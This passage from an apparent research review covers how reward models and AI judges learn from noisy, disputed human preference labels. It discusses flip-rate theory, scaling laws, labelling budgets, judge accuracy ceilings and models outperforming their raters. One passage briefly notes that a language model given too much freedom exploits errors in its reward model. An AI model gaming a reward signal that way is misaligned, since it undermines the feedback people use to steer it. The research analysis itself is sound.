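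Gao and colleagues compared random label flips with two kinds that were more common on close pairs, and all three did similar harm at the same overall rate. None of them systematically favoured the worse answer on a recognisable group of pairs, so the result does not show that a bias raters share, such as a preference for confident errors, would do as little harm.

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) worked out why performance can stay high even as the share of wrong labels grows. A language model represents each text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. If the points for items with one correct answer cluster around one direction, and those for items with the opposite answer cluster around another, the model only needs to find a boundary between the clusters to classify new items. Each wrong label pulls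 the boundary the wrong way, but random errors largely cancel across many items.

Their theorem concerns the share of new pairs that the model puts in the wrong order after a limited amount of training. If the clusters are far enough apart, this error is at most a constant times

exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is the number of dimensions and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The flip rate does not appear in this limit. It matters only through a condition: ε must stay below one half by a margin that shrinks as the number of training items, N, grows. The margin is proportional to ((2 + γ)/γ)√(log N / N). With enough well-separated data, the error can therefore stay near zero while ε rises most of the way to one half.

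The result depends heavily on γ. In the paper's 512-dimensional simulations, the exponential factor is about 10⁻⁴⁵ at γ = 2 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. For loosely packed or poorly separated data, the number of items needed to keep the error low grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from no flips to ε = 0.4 multiplies this lower bound by 25, and halving γ multiplies it by four.

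Im and Li tested these predictions by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on statements about AI behaviour, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. One set of statements was about willingness to make acausal trades, which means cooperating with agents that one cannot influence or communicate with. The model's representations of the two kinds of statement in this set were separated by a distance of 18.3, and accuracy did not drop much until the flip rate was fairly high. The other set was about a desire to remove safety precautions. Its distance was only 5.1, and accuracy began to fall steadily at a much lower flip rate. Accuracy on both sets fell to chance when 50% of the labels were flipped.

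Robustness also depended on the model. A version of Llama trained to follow instructions separated the statements more clearly and tolerated more flipped labels, while a smaller version did worse on both counts. Noise in the same preference dataset can therefore harm one model more than another, and one could not tell which from the agreement rate alone. However, these statements had clear labels to begin with, and sorting them is simpler than judging between two competent essays.

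### How gains grow with the number of comparisons

If random errors cancel, developers could compensate for noisy labels by collecting more labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much this helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of quality and had it make 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to 1,000 requests. For the noisy version, they drew each label at random using probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of the labels, more often when the model had scored the two answers similarly.

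They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. Each small model then picked its favourite from up to 8,192 answers to new requests, and the large model scored the choice. The gain was how far the chosen answers scored above the average answer, using the best-performing number of candidates for each small model. With M comparisons, it closely followed

gain ≈ a + b√(log M)

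where a and b are constants fitted to the data.

The square root of a logarithm comes from picking the best of many answers. If answer quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers is expected to be about σ√(2 log m) above average. This grows slowly with m because each further improvement is much rarer than the last. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and, in the paper's simplified model, provide no information about any others. The expected gain therefore cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)), even with perfect labels.

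Noisy labels can still produce gains that grow at this rate. The proof takes about √(2M) answers, where M is the number of comparisons, and compares every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, that is 774 answers, each compared with the 773 others. A few hundred noisy votes are enough to judge an answer's quality fairly reliably, even though no pair appears twice. As M grows, the loss from noise becomes negligible compared with the gain.

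The gain also depends on how far training can move the language model from its starting point. If K is the maximum distance allowed, measured as a statistical divergence, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K). With both limits, the gain is therefore proportional to √(min(log M, K)). Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in line with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one lets the language model exploit errors in the reward model.

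Gains grow slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. Under the fitted law, an equal further gain would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, or 4,000 times as many. For the same reason, random flips reduce the gain fairly little. If 300,000 labels with a 25% flip rate carry as much information as 75,000 correct ones, the flips remove about a fifth of the gain from increasing M from 600 to 300,000. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines the law with the 1/(1 − 2ε)² factor from a different setting.

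With noisy labels, the law explained 95.1% of the variation in the smallest models' gains, but a plain logarithm explained 95.4%. The experiment is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers increased M by adding new requests, so part of the gain may have come from more varied requests. The labels were also flipped at random, and no pair's label was more likely than not to be flipped. Because the same large model supplied the labels and scored the results, the scoring could not expose any bias in the labels.

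Real data can behave much worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on a very large collection of preferences, reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. Performance rose steadily when the team combined human checking with automatic filtering to select and correct the pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 of the resulting pairs, 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Slow returns from adding data explain part of this, but curation would have mattered less if the only errors in the unchecked labels had been independent random flips. The unchecked pairs probably also contained shared errors, or comparisons that taught the model little that was relevant to the tests.

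### Repeat ratings or new pairs

A developer who can afford three more labels can ask three people about one pair or ask one person about each of three pairs. At ε = 0.25, the majority of three people is right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4%

Taking the majority of three labels on one pair lowers the flip rate from 25% to 15.6%, but labeling three different pairs once each probably yields more information for the same money. If the information in a label is proportional to (1 − 2ε)², as the data requirements above suggest, the majority label is worth 0.47 correct labels. The three single labels are worth 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total, which is 59% more.

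| Flip rate | Three-person majority is right | Value of one majority label | Value of three single labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.2% | 0.89 | 1.92 |
| 25% | 84.4% | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 64.8% | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Labeling new pairs is more informative than relabeling the same ones at every flip rate ε. Repeated labels help most when labels are poor, but even as ε approaches one half, single labels on three new pairs provide a third more information than one majority label from three votes. This is partly because a majority label hides whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. Keeping all three votes helps, but is still less informative than labeling three different pairs. At ε = 0.25, the majority label provides 0.37 bits, the three separate votes on one pair provide 0.45, and three votes on different pairs provide 0.57.

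*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concludes that, for classification, labeling many examples once each is better when examples are cheap and labels expensive, provided the workers are good enough. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), which studied drawing boxes around objects in images, found that repeat labels justified their cost only when the training method used each annotator's labels separately.

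Developers can also save money by asking for repeat votes only when they might change the result. If the first two of three raters agree, the third cannot alter the majority. At ε = 0.25 the first two agree 62.5% of the time, so stopping early saves about 21% of the votes. *Minority Reports* (2025) used a more elaborate policy for labelling images that cut costs by 35% and kept more than 99.9% of the original majority labels. But a policy that preserves majority labels doesn't necessarily train the best model. Even with early stopping, each vote in the example is worth 0.20 correct labels, compared with 0.25 for a vote on a new pair.

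The case for new pairs fails in several situations:

- **New pairs are expensive.** For long professional tasks like those in GDPval, a second opinion on existing work can cost much less than a new piece of work.
- **The labels are for a test.** A wrong label in a test set misgrades every model, and errors cannot cancel within a single item.
- **The flip rate is unknown.** Repeats are the most direct way to estimate it, and the unbiased loss needs that estimate.
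- **The new pairs add nothing new.** Three near-copies of one comparison are little better than three votes on it.
- **Raters share an error.** Three people who all trust the more confident answer will agree on the wrong one, and new pairs from the same people will repeat the mistake.
- **Raters differ in taste.** One vote on each pair cannot show whether readers are split 80–20 or 55–45 on any of them.

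### When the minority is not wrong

The main objection to all these methods and experiments is that they assume each pair has one right answer. A researcher who reverses 25% of the labels knows which ones are wrong, but in real disputes over chatbot answers, most disagreement seems to come from taste or unclear requests. Gao and colleagues describe 20% to 40% of preference pairs as noisy, but that range includes crowdworkers' disagreements with experts, and some of those workers may have wanted something different from what the experts wanted.

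The difference between sincere dissent and random flips matters less if a developer only wants to learn the majority's preference. Sincere dissent shrinks the majority's lead, as random flips do, but it cannot reverse the lead on any pair, because the majority is by definition the larger group. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can learn what most people prefer from labels on which many individuals disagree.

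The corrections themselves are riskier because they can treat sincere disagreement as error. Suppose 80% of readers sincerely prefer the couplets and 20% sincerely prefer the looser poem, so the true flip rate is zero. A developer who mistakes the dissent for error and sets ε to 0.2 in the unbiased loss will train the model to predict that 100% of readers prefer the couplets, because (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 1. A symmetric loss has the same effect without anyone choosing a flip rate. *DPO-PRO*, another variant of DPO, penalises the model for being overconfident when the preference signal is weak. This leaves room for the minority preference, but the model still does not learn which readers hold it.

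## How well trained judges predict contested preferences

Disagreement among raters sets a ceiling on how well a judge model can predict their preferences. Many judges' scores on subjective tests level off between 50% and 70%, possibly because they are near that ceiling. But a judge may also have learned from people whose standards differ from those of the test's raters, or it may miss qualities on which the raters agree. Comparing several judges on the same labels helps to tell these causes apart. Luck aside, the ceiling on a test is at least as high as the best score any model has reached on it, so if one judge scores 53% and another scores 82%, disagreement among the raters does not explain the first score.

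### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. For each question, they drew two answers and treated the one with more net votes as the winner. They then measured the models' average penalty, −log P, on 12 test sets from other sources.

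On three tests of answers with planted errors, irrelevant material or missing parts, the penalty fell steadily with more training data at every model size. On six tests with checkable answers, such as maths and coding problems, the largest model improved throughout, the middle one improved on only some tests, and the smallest improved on none. On three tests of subjective preference, the penalty soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

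A ceiling could make the penalty level off, because disagreement keeps it above zero even for a perfect predictor, but it would not make the penalty rise. The plateau also appeared on a test labelled mostly by GPT-4, where disagreement between people is not the main source of noise. Other models did better on the same human votes. When the researchers trained their models further on ordinary preference datasets, accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, ranged from 63.2% to 68.9% after an adjustment for style. The larger model was ahead in every matched comparison. Starting from the forum-trained model raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points in all six cases, so the forum votes contained information about subjective preferences that the plateau had hidden.

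The researchers attribute this to a conflict over style. Early in training, their models were right on 82% of forum pairs where users had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where users had preferred the shorter one. Further training raised accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and left it about the same on the others, so the models came to depend less on length. Such a judge scores lower on a test whose raters favour long, heavily formatted answers.

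To check this, the researchers added four features to each prediction (length, lists, headings and bold text) and fitted each feature's weight to the test. After this adjustment, the largest model beat the middle one on the two tests with human labels. But more forum data still brought no improvement, which they call an open question. The adjustment also made little difference on HelpSteer2, where trained raters had followed detailed guidelines. Style therefore explains only part of the plateau.

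Overconfidence is another possible explanation for the lack of progress. If 80% of readers prefer the goldfish couplets, a model that gives the couplets an 80% chance of being preferred has an average penalty of 0.50, while one that gives them 99% has a penalty of 0.93. Growing confidence could therefore raise a model's penalty without changing its choices. However, the style analysis also rescaled each model's score gaps to suit the test, which would correct general overconfidence, and the lack of progress remained.

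That leaves other differences in standards. Stack Exchange users reward answers that solve a technical problem, while visitors to Chatbot Arena may want a joke or a letter. Two tests offer some support for this explanation. In both, reward models picked the best of 256 answers and an AI grader judged the choice. In one test, the grader was told to look for concise answers, and the reward models' choices kept improving until about 10 million training comparisons. In the other, the grader was asked only which output people would prefer, and the largest model's choices were best after 0.6 million. The two tests also used different requests, but a human ceiling seems unlikely to explain such different stopping points.

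### Two tests of literary judgment

Two studies of creative writing seem to give opposite results on whether written reasoning helps models predict preferences. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, on which ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% and the best model that writes out its reasoning before choosing scored 81.8%. On the benchmark from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), ordinary reward models reached 78%, and adding written reasoning reduced this to 72%.

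The two teams built their pairs very differently:

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 20 language models | Users of a Reddit forum for short fiction |
| Source of the labels | Trained annotators, who scored texts from 0 to 3 | Readers' upvotes |
| Close pairs | Kept only if two of three annotators agreed and the scores differed by at least a point | Kept only if the votes differed by at least 25% |
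| Length | Large differences removed, but preferred English texts still averaged 1,450 words against 840 | Balanced, so the longer story wins half the time |
| Test pairs | 1,200 English and 600 Chinese | 2,480 English |
| What the reward models learned from | Other data | 43,827 pairs labelled in the same way |

The last row probably explains most of the difference between 52.7% and 78%. LitBench's reward models were trained on tens of thousands of choices by the same community. Small language models without that training also did poorly on LitBench's test. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 58.1% when asked which story was better, while a reward model built from a Llama model of the same size reached 78% after training on the forum's votes. The quality of the training pairs also mattered. Reddit stories posted early have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only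 pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. When they left out either this rule or the balancing by length, a small model levelled off at 65% or 70% on the same test, despite having at least nine times as many training pairs.

The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The 81.8% is one model's score in English, while the 52.7% is an average of four models over two languages. Averaged over both languages, the three reasoning models score about 64.5%. Two of them have 7 billion parameters each but scored 81.8% and 56.8% in English, so neither reasoning nor size explains the 25-point gap. The researchers also prompted 14 general language models to act as judges, and those that reasoned at length did no better than the rest.

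The average for ordinary reward models is also shaky. One of the four was made for judging maths, and its English results match those of another model in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. A third scored 62.6% in English, well above chance and level with one of the reasoning models. *Beyond Correctness* also emphasises how much accuracy varies between genres, but some of that variation probably comes from tiny samples. The scores of 18.2% and 81.8% on Chinese poetry match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11.

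LitBench is a better test of whether reasoning helps, because Fein and colleagues trained similar models on the same pairs with and without reasoning. The reasoning models learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, which picked the more popular story only 70.2% of the time when it acted as a judge. Those explanations may have drawn the models' attention to qualities that Reddit readers did not vote for. The result therefore shows that training on GPT-4.1's explanations made these models worse at predicting Reddit votes. Reasoning may be more useful where the raters applied a written rubric, as the annotators for WritingPreferenceBench did, but neither study tests that directly.

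Neither 52.7% nor 78% seems to be a limit set by human disagreement. Another model reached 81.8% on the same English labels that some reward models predicted at near-chance accuracy. Both teams removed close pairs, so the remaining labels are easier to predict than readers' opinions in general.

Fein and colleagues also tested their trained judge on new stories. They had two language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers then compared each pair. They chose the judge's favourite 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. The judge's score may have fallen from 78% partly because these stories were written by AI rather than people, but 57% may also be better than it looks. If these crowdworkers agreed with each other as rarely as the general readers who judged literary excerpts for Chakrabarty and colleagues,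 even the best possible judge would match one reader's choices only 54% to 64% of the time.

### Standards that are hard to put into words

A judge that works from a written rubric, or has to write out its reasons, can use only what words convey. Spangher and colleagues found that their models predicted people's choices better from the texts themselves than from written criteria. They also looked at concepts that one model could not pass to another in words, and found that people agreed moderately or well on 76% of these concepts.

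People largely shared most of these concepts, so the difficulty was in describing them. Rewriting a rubric might not help a judge recognise such a concept, but training it on examples might. This fits LitBench, where training on votes worked better than prompting a strong model or training a judge to write explanations. For the other 24%, disagreement between people may well be part of the problem. The 76% figure also covers only agreement about the concepts, not about which text is better. Two readers may both notice that a story is understated, but only one may like it for that reason.

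### Designers' choices and a mistaken ceiling

In *TASTE*, nine existing AI judges did little better than chance, matching the majority vote of five designers on 49.9% to 54.3% of image pairs. The best judge had been trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, but people had judged those images as photographs or pictures, without a designer's attention to type and layout. Six of the nine were general vision-language models, which often chose by position. When the researchers swapped the two images, these models picked the same side on 44% to 87% of pairs. When a model chose the same image both times, it matched the designers 55% to 66% of the time. Much of the shortfall therefore came from position bias, which is unrelated to designers' tastes.

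The researchers then trained a small network on the designers' own votes. A larger, unchanged model turned the request and both images into lists of numbers, and the network learned to predict the choice from these. Versions that scored each image separately reached at most 58.3%. One that compared the two images directly reached 61.1%, but this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers picked that version as the best of several on the same validation pairs.

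*TASTE* compares this result with its ceiling of 74.1%, which is meant to be one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. But the formula (the size of the majority divided by five) also counts the designer's own vote. This error matters only when the panel splits 3–2. Each of the three designers in the majority is then compared with a 2–2 tie, which counts as half a match, and each of the two in the minority is compared with a 3–1 majority against them. On average, a designer matches the other four (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 30% of the time, not the 60% the formula gives.

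| Panel's vote | Share of pairs | One designer, own vote included | One designer, own vote left out | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 80% | 80% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 60% | 30% | 60.2% |
| All pairs | 100% | 74.1% | 60.2% | 61.1% |

With the correction, the model predicts the panel's preference about as well as a single designer does, instead of 13 points worse. The targets still differ slightly, because the model had to match a majority of five and the designer a majority of four.

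The model matches one designer but is still below the highest accuracy possible. The panel's votes are roughly what we would expect if designers in general split 70–30 on every pair, which would make 17% of votes unanimous, 39% 4–1 and 44% 3–2. In that case, a perfect predictor would match a five-person majority about 84% of the time. The split must vary more than this across real pairs, so the true ceiling is probably lower, but the unanimous votes also suggest that the model can improve. When all five designers chose the same image, the model chose the other one more than a third of the time. Designers may occasionally all agree by chance, but disagreement among them cannot explain most of those errors.

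### One judge, three targets

How accurate a judge appears depends on whether it is compared with one rater, the majority or underlying quality. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) allows all three comparisons. It tests whether image generators draw better when they first write a plan. A vision-language model, acting as the judge, scored each image 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched a reference description. Four people scored 168 of the images on the same scale without knowing how the generator had made them. This task involves less taste than choosing the more attractive image, but two people gave the same score only 57.6% of the time.

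The judge agreed with each individual rater at least as well as the raters agreed with each other on average. Its weighted kappa with each rater was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the average between two raters was 0.53.

The judge agreed with the majority vote of the four people at a kappa of 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two of them. This comparison favours the judge, because a majority vote contains fewer individual slips than one person's score. It is fairer to compare each person with the average of the other three, which gave correlations of 0.59 to 0.66, while the judge's correlation with the average of all four was 0.70. An average of four people is a little more reliable than an average of three, but by a rough calculation that would raise the people's correlations by only about 3%, too little to close the gap.

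The judge was therefore slightly better than a typical rater at predicting the group, but it was probably well short of the ceiling. The formula that Uto used for two essay graders extends to k raters as

√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between two raters. If ρ is about 0.53, a perfect judge would have a correlation of 0.73 with one person and 0.90 with the average of four. This treats kappa as a correlation and assumes that people's errors are independent, so the figures are approximate.

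**Underlying quality** is whether the image shows what the description says. In a second round, two people scored images for 40 new descriptions under several conditions. In one, the generator worked from the short reference description, and in another it worked from its own much longer plan. The judge rated images made from the reference description 0.38 points higher on average than those made from the plan. The people put the average difference at 0.03, and each of them separately found almost none. The judge seems to have favoured images made from the reference description for a reason the people did not share.

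This was not apparent from the judge's strong agreement in the first round, which had only 21 images for each condition, too few to detect a bias smaller than about 0.45 points. Xu, Zeng and Zhao dropped their claim that the short description produced better images and concluded only that it did as well as the long plan. A developer using the same judge to train a generator would have had no such check and could have rewarded the wrong feature thousands of times.

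### Predicting how raters will divide

A judge that only names the likely winner treats a 95–5 vote and a 55–45 vote alike. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between an ordinary reward model's two scores does not reliably distinguish such votes either. They tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose individual ratings they had released, by treating small gaps as a sign of dispute and measuring detection with ROC AUC, on which guessing gives 0.5. Models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on every individual vote did not help.

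One reason may be that a gap of zero can mean two things. Readers may find both goldfish poems equally pleasant, or half may love one poem and half the other. To separate these cases, the researchers had the reward model predict an average score and a spread for each answer. The model uses these to calculate how likely a rater is to call the pair a tie, prefer one answer slightly or prefer it strongly. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until these probabilities match the share of raters who gave each judgment.

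This raised detection on MultiPref from 0.46 to 0.62. A related model, which predicts how many raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Accuracy at predicting individual votes on MultiPref rose only from 66.3% to 66.4%, because the best guess about an unknown rater's vote is still the more popular answer.

Knowing which pairs are contested also helps in checking tests of chatbots. Zhang and colleagues ran their model on WildBench, a test that uses an AI grader to score answers to real users' requests, and read the 50 requests that the model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused. In all 21, the grader preferred the chatbots that complied. Such a test would penalise a cautious chatbot for its position on a question that divides people.

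Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to state the share of raters who would prefer the second answer. One version learned from 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, by imitating the observed shares. The other learned from 50,000 pairs with one label each, through a reward of

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated share and y is 1 if the rater preferred the second answer and 0 otherwise. Although no single label reveals the split, the reward is highest on average when p is the true share. If 80% of raters prefer the second answer, stating 80% earns 0.84 on average and stating 100% earns 0.80.

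The version trained on single labels, based on Google's Gemma-2-9B, matched the majority on 87.1% of test pairs, against 83.1% for the version trained on ten labels per pair. Its stated shares were also closer to the observed ones. This agrees with the earlier case for labelling new pairs instead of repeating old ones but does not prove it, because the two versions also used different training methods. The labels came from another language model adopting randomly chosen personas instead of from people, and its disagreements may not resemble human ones. On a separate test with three human raters per pair, the same judge matched the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4.

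An average and a spread can still misdescribe a divided audience. If half the readers give a poem 9 out of 10 and half give it 2, the average is 5.5, which nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from image generation that allows for more than one common score. The model starts with a random number and refines it in steps into a score for the answer. Repeating this from different random numbers produces a collection of scores, which can cluster around both 9 and 2.

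The researchers report that the scores formed more separate peaks for answers on which repeated human ratings disagreed more. The method performed at least as well as reward models with simpler outputs when both used the same data and underlying language model. However, a wide spread of scores may reflect the model's uncertainty about an unfamiliar answer as well as disagreement among readers. When the training data contained only pairwise choices, the researchers had to invent target scores a fixed distance apart, so those data did not show how strongly anyone preferred one answer to the other.

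### Modelling one person's taste

A predicted split shows how many readers will dissent but not which ones. Peng and colleagues trained a personal model for each designer in DesignPref, and these models can show who will dissent. They beat the pooled model even though it was trained on 20 times as many examples.

More data cannot make up for the information that a pooled model lacks. Suppose 14 of the 20 designers always prefer a calm screen and six always prefer a dense one. A pooled model that sees only the screens can be right at most 70% of the time, however many votes it is trained on. A personal model that has learned which kind of screen a designer likes could be right every time, so the one-rater ceiling for DesignPref does not apply to personal models. But a personal model can beat the pooled model without passing this ceiling, since the pooled model may have fallen short of it.

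A person's consistency limits how accurately a personal model can predict their choices. If a designer departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, no model can predict more than 90% of their choices from the screens and their past votes. A developer can estimate this limit by asking the designer some questions more than once.

The more immediate problem is the amount of data from each person. DesignPref had 600 comparisons from each designer, all on one kind of work, whereas the personal models in PRISM-X had only about 45 ratings per person, on many subjects, and brought little gain. Few chatbot users would complete hundreds of comparisons, and the preferences of those who did might change before the model had learned them.

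## Whether a model can outdo the raters it learned from

A model that predicts its raters perfectly also repeats their mistakes. To do better than the raters, there has to be some standard by which they can be wrong, such as whether a diagnosis is correct or a chess move loses the game. Where such a standard exists, the claim that a model has outdone its raters can mean three things:

- **It beats the typical rater**, so it is right more often than the raters are on average.
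- **It beats the best rater**, so no individual rater is as accurate.
- **It beats the consensus**, so it is right more often than the majority vote.

The evidence gets weaker down the list.

### Averaging and shared error

Suppose five raters each decide which of two answers to a factual question is correct. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

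0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 83.7%

With 25 such raters, the majority is right 98% of the time. A model that learned to give the majority's answer would therefore be right more often than any of the raters it learned from.

Beating the best rater is harder when raters differ in skill. If one of the five is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 65% of the time, the average is still 70% and the majority is still right 84% of the time, but that is worse than the best rater. A weighted vote in which the other four overrule the best rater only when they all agree is right 90.4% of the time, slightly more often than the best rater alone.

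Neither kind of vote corrects errors that all the raters share. Suppose all five raters are wrong on the same 20% of questions, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more confident. To keep their 70% average, they must be right 87.5% of the time on the other questions. The majority is then right on 98.4% of those, or 79% of all questions, and adding more raters cannot raise this above 80%.

| Panel of five | Average rater | Best rater | Two raters agree | Majority of five | Majority of a very large panel |
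|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, independent errors | 70% | 70% | 58% | 84% | 100% |
| One better rater, independent errors | 70% | 90% | 57.5% | 84% | 100% |
| Equal skill, shared blind spot | 70% | 70% | 82.5% | 79% | 80% |

The panel with the blind spot agrees far more often than the others, but its majority is the least accurate. Shared error therefore limits how much averaging can help. An agreement rate cannot reveal this error and can even make it look like reliability.

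### A network trained on disagreeing doctors

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues showed in *Who Said What* (2017) that a network could do better than its labels suggested. They trained it to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-point scale. The doctors who supplied the training grades agreed with each other only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same image twice gave the same grade 70.7% of the time.

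Three retinal specialists graded every test image and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. A network trained on the doctors' average opinion matched the specialists' consensus 76.2% of the time. The researchers then had the network predict each doctor's opinion separately and averaged the predictions, which raised this to 78.1%. Giving some doctors more weight than others raised it to 79.4%.

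Under the square-root limit derived by Xu, Walder and Xu, two doctors who agree 55.4% of the time can have an average accuracy of at most √0.554, or 74.4%, so the network was probably better than the typical doctor. This comparison is rough because the agreement figure may come from a harder mix of images than the test. The paper on the network also does not compare it with individual doctors on the test images, so it cannot show that the network beat the best of them.

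One weakness of the weights is that a doctor would lose influence for making unusual errors but not for making the same errors as everyone else. This is because the network learned the weights by comparing the predicted opinions of some doctors with the recorded opinions of others.

Guan and colleagues tested the effect of labeling errors on handwritten digits. A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of test digits. When the researchers replaced half the labels with random wrong ones, it misread 2.29%, and with 80% of the labels wrong it misread only 8.23%. The network could still learn because the correct digit remained the most common label. If 80% of the labels on images of a 7 are wrong and the errors are spread evenly across the other nine digits, 20% of the labels are still 7 and about 9% are each of the other digits. A pairwise comparison has only one wrong answer,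 so a model trained on labels that are wrong 80% of the time would learn to choose the worse output.

### Chess players and their consensus

Chess allows a stricter test because ratings measure how well people and programs play. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in games between people on the website Lichess. The models saw only the text of the moves and the result of each game. One learned from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

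The researchers define transcendence as outperforming the best of the experts who produced the training data. They first prove that plain imitation cannot achieve it. Suppose k experts contribute equally to the data, and expert i plays move y in position x with probability f_i(y|x). A model that imitates the data perfectly plays each move with the average probability

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

The average quality of the model's moves then equals the average of the experts' quality, so it cannot exceed that of the best expert.

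The model can do better if it plays its most probable move more often. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, or τ. The program usually raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Imagine three players who each find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make a blunder that neither of the others would make. A model that imitates the three perfectly plays the best move 60% of the time and each blunder 13.3% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, it plays the best move 87% of the time, and that share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

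Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that it produces transcendence exactly when always playing the most popular move would beat the best expert. This condition can fail when many players make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model that imitates them perfectly falls into it 60% of the time, while a low-temperature model falls into it every time.

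In the experiment, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players choose sensibly most of the time and lose through occasional blunders.

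The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. The researchers suggest this is because its training games were less diverse. In positions that came up often enough to measure, stronger players' moves varied less, so there were fewer individual errors to cancel out. It may also be that a small model that is not given the board position cannot play much above 1500, whatever games it learns from. Three models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

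In the experiment, a model outperformed its best teachers, but it did so by following their consensus. The researchers say this is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

Raters may also know different things, which gives a model more to learn from than a vote. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform every source of its training data, and tests each using simulated experts who write about a network of invented facts.

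**Denoising** works like a majority vote. Each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and held random wrong beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature, but was about as accurate as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

**Skill selection** means learning each subject from the people who know it. The researchers note that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can be wrong. A model can still learn the right answers if experts write more about their own subjects than other people do. For two experts, a and b, the condition is that the average of

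(quality of a − quality of b) × (share written by a − share written by b)

over the test questions is positive. In other words, whoever is better on a question should usually have written more about it. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough such experts, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

Preference datasets often don't match raters to the subjects they know. If a developer assigns comparisons at random, a lawyer judges as many poems as contracts, and the lawyer's votes on poems count as much as a poet's. Sending each comparison to a suitable rater, or letting raters skip what they don't understand, would improve the match.

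**Skill generalisation** means answering questions that none of the experts could. For example, one expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, so only someone who had learned from both could name the birthplace of the book's author. A model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. Of the three routes, this is the only one where a vote among the experts could not have produced the answer. But the questions were about invented facts and had exact answers, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for judging which story is better.

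### Choosing among drafts

So far the model and its raters have been doing the same task. When a model writes and people only judge, the raters' writing ability doesn't limit the model's, because judging is easier than writing.

The simplest way to use this is best-of-N selection: the model writes N drafts and a judge picks one. Suppose the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve, and the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with quality. The best-scoring draft will on average exceed the mean draft by

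gain = ρ × m_N

standard deviations, where m_N is how far the best of N random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean. For 16 draws, m_N is 1.77. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gains about 0.9 standard deviations, enough to make the chosen draft better than 81% of the model's drafts.

| Drafts | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
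| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
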